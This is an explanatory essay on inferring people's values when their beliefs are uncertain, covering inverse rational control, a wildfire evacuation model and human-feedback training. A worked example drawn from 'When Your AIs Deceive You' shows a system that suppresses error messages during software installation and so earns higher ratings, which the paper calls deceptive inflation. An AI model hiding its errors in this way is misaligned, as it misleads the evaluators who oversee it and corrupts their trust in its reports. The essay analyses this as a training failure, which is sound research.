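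Neuroscientists infer beliefs and values together using *inverse rational control*, a method for people and animals who see only part of what is going on. It assumes the subject plans as well as possible using a model of the task that may be wrong. The researcher describes the subject's model and preferences with a few numbers, such as how fast the subject thinks she is moving and how much she minds the effort of steering. A computer works out the best behaviour for each combination of numbers, and the researcher keeps the combination that makes the recorded actions most probable.

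The short list of numbers makes this inference feasible, but the result can be wrong if the list leaves out a cause of the behaviour. In the steering task, someone who stops short of a distant target may think she has already travelled far enough, or she may find travelling tiresome. If the model includes only one of these explanations, it will attribute all her stopping short to it. Raising the prize for accuracy would help separate the two, because a larger prize should make someone who finds travelling tiresome go further but shouldn't correct a mistaken sense of speed.

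People's beliefs can depend on what they want. Rawat and Rust describe a model in which learning about the world takes effort, so a person first decides how closely to pay attention and then acts on what she notices. A researcher can use it to infer both her rewards and how much effort attention takes her. A resident who never checked the fire map may have thought it wasn't worth the trouble, in which case her ignorance is a clue to what she values.

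| Approach | What the researcher takes as known | What the actions must reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | Beliefs match the facts | Rewards |
| Study of tennis serves | Winning is worth 1 and losing 0 | Beliefs |
| Reddy and colleagues | Rewards on the training tasks | Beliefs, then rewards on new tasks |
| Inverse rational control | A short list of possible mistakes and costs | Beliefs and costs together |

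### Why the wildfire model yields no values

The wildfire model has no reward and no planner, only an action model learned from what people did. If 20% of frightened residents stay, some may be protecting animals, some may be waiting for a husband who has the car, and some may have frozen. The action model learns that 20% stay, but it can't separate preference from habit. An AI system that used it to infer what people want would wrongly infer that everyone who froze wanted to stay.

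To infer values, a modeller would have to replace the action model with something like

$$p(a \mid \mathbf{b}) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_x p(x \mid a, \mathbf{b})\, u(x)\Big)$$

where $x$ is a possible outcome and $u(x)$ is how much the resident wants it. The new part that depends on beliefs, $p(x \mid a, \mathbf{b})$, is what she expects to follow from each action.

A resident who is sure that her home will burn may think it will burn whether she leaves or stays. If so, that belief gives her no reason to choose one over the other, however much she loves the house. The relevant belief is about whether she could save it by staying with a hose, and the survey's six statements don't cover that.

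Inferring values also requires a roughly accurate estimate of the probability that the resident herself assigns to the fire. In the opening example, changing this probability from 0.02 to 0.3 changed the limit on her possible loss by a factor of 15. The wildfire model's outputs are a different kind of probability, and the survey tested only how they ranked residents.

### Judging what one can't fully see

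Much of what AI systems learn about human values comes from people's judgements of the systems' behaviour rather than from watching people act. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate or compare a system's behaviour, and developers fit a reward model to these judgements and train the system to score well on it. An evaluator who sees only part of the behaviour judges what she believes the system did.

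*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) models that belief explicitly with a function $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$, the probability that the evaluator gives to each full course of events $\vec s$ after observing $\vec o$. In one example, a system installs software and can suppress the error messages. When the evaluator sees an empty log, she has to guess whether nothing went wrong or the system hid an error.

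If $G(\vec s)$ is how good she would think the course of events was if she could see all of it, her average rating of what she observes is

$$\sum_{\vec s} B(\vec s \mid \vec o)\, G(\vec s)$$

Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 to her and a failure she hears about is worth −5. A hidden failure is worth −8, because nobody knows to repair it. She thinks a clean log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure, so she rates it 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−8) = 8.2. Two systems each succeed half the time.

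| | Average rating | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its errors | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Hides its errors | 8.2 | 1.0 |

Training on her ratings favours the system that hides its errors, though she would prefer the other one if she could see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* calls this kind of failure *deceptive inflation*, in which a system makes its performance look better than it is. It also describes *overjustification*, in which a system wastes effort on making a good impression, and gives conditions under which training on such feedback must produce at least one of these failures.

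### When modelling the evaluator's beliefs helps

If developers know what the evaluator believes, they can sometimes infer what she wants from her ratings. *When Your AIs Deceive You* shows that her feedback may then determine $G$ up to an added constant, but that some ambiguity remains in other realistic cases.

The software example shows both. Let $x$ be the worth of a success and $y$ the worth of a hidden failure. Her rating of a clean log says only that

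$$0.9x + 0.1y = 8.2$$

This fits the true values, 10 and −8, but it also fits 9 and 1, which would make a hidden failure mildly good. Knowing her beliefs exactly isn't enough to determine which pair is correct.

Now suppose she also rates logs that are clean but suspiciously short, and thinks that 40% of those hide a failure. She rates them 2.8 on average. If successes and hidden failures are each worth the same with either kind of log, then

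$$0.6x + 0.4y = 2.8$$

and the only solution to the two equations is $x = 10$ and $y = -8$. The developers have learned how bad she thinks hidden failures are even though she has never knowingly seen one. They can do this because her suspicion varies and they know by how much.

Developers will rarely know anyone's beliefs exactly, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) tries to relax the requirement that they do. Its idea of "belief model covering" is, roughly, that developers may not need the evaluator's exact beliefs if they have a model rich enough to represent them. The paper tentatively proposes that the internal representations of a large pretrained AI model, suitably adapted, might serve this purpose. The wildfire model uses its language model in a similar way, and both approaches raise the worry that the representations may follow only what people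 like the evaluator would be expected to believe, rather than what they actually believe.

### Another way to be wrong

Supporters of belief models can point out that a method without one still makes assumptions about beliefs. In effect, it assumes that the resident knows the risk and the evaluator sees the hidden errors. When this kind of assumption was false in Reddy and colleagues' simulation, the standard method learned the wrong rewards, while the method with a belief model learned accurate ones.

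But a bad belief model can do more harm than none. Suppose the developers reverse the evaluator's suspicions and think she suspects 40% of ordinary clean logs and 10% of the short ones. Her ratings are still 8.2 and 2.8, but the solution becomes $x = 1$ and $y = 19$. The system would learn that she wants hidden failures and hardly cares about success. Without a belief model, it would have learned only to produce clean logs, which is also bad, but less so.

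Smaller errors can matter too, because of shaping. In the shelter example, suppose the shelter has a potential of 1,000 instead of 10. The reward is now −905 for the drive and 100 for each hour in the shelter, and the total for leaving is still −5. This reward function fits her behaviour on the open road as well as the other two do. But if drivers have even a 1% chance of being turned back, the total falls to about −14 and staying looks better, so a tiny mistake about the road leads to a wrong conclusion about what she should do.

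A researcher can avoid the most extreme cases by preferring rewards of moderate size, but the general problem is well established. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) concluded that very mild errors in the assumed model of people's behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

That result means that assuming people's beliefs are correct is dangerous when they are mistaken, and that a model of their beliefs helps only if it is close to the truth. Rawat and Rust wrote in August 2026 that there was still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who reason imperfectly, or on telling whether people act badly because they can't find the best action or because their beliefs are wrong.

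A belief model seems worth using when separate evidence supports it, but risky when its only support is that it helps fit the same behaviour or ratings used to infer the values. Without separate evidence, it is safer to calculate the values under several plausible beliefs. For the resident who stayed, the limit on her possible loss then ranges from 67 to 1,000, depending on which belief is assumed, which is a good reason to ask her about the horses before sending the trailer elsewhere.

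For human feedback, separate evidence may be fairly easy to collect. Developers could recover the suppressed messages for a random sample of installations and show them to the evaluator. Her ratings of those runs would show directly how much she values a success and a hidden failure. If she rated a success 10 and a hidden failure −8, her rating of 8.2 for an ordinary clean log would imply that she suspects a 10% chance of a hidden failure. Reddy and colleagues follow the same order, first learning what someone believes where her values are known, and only then relying on those beliefs where her values are unknown.
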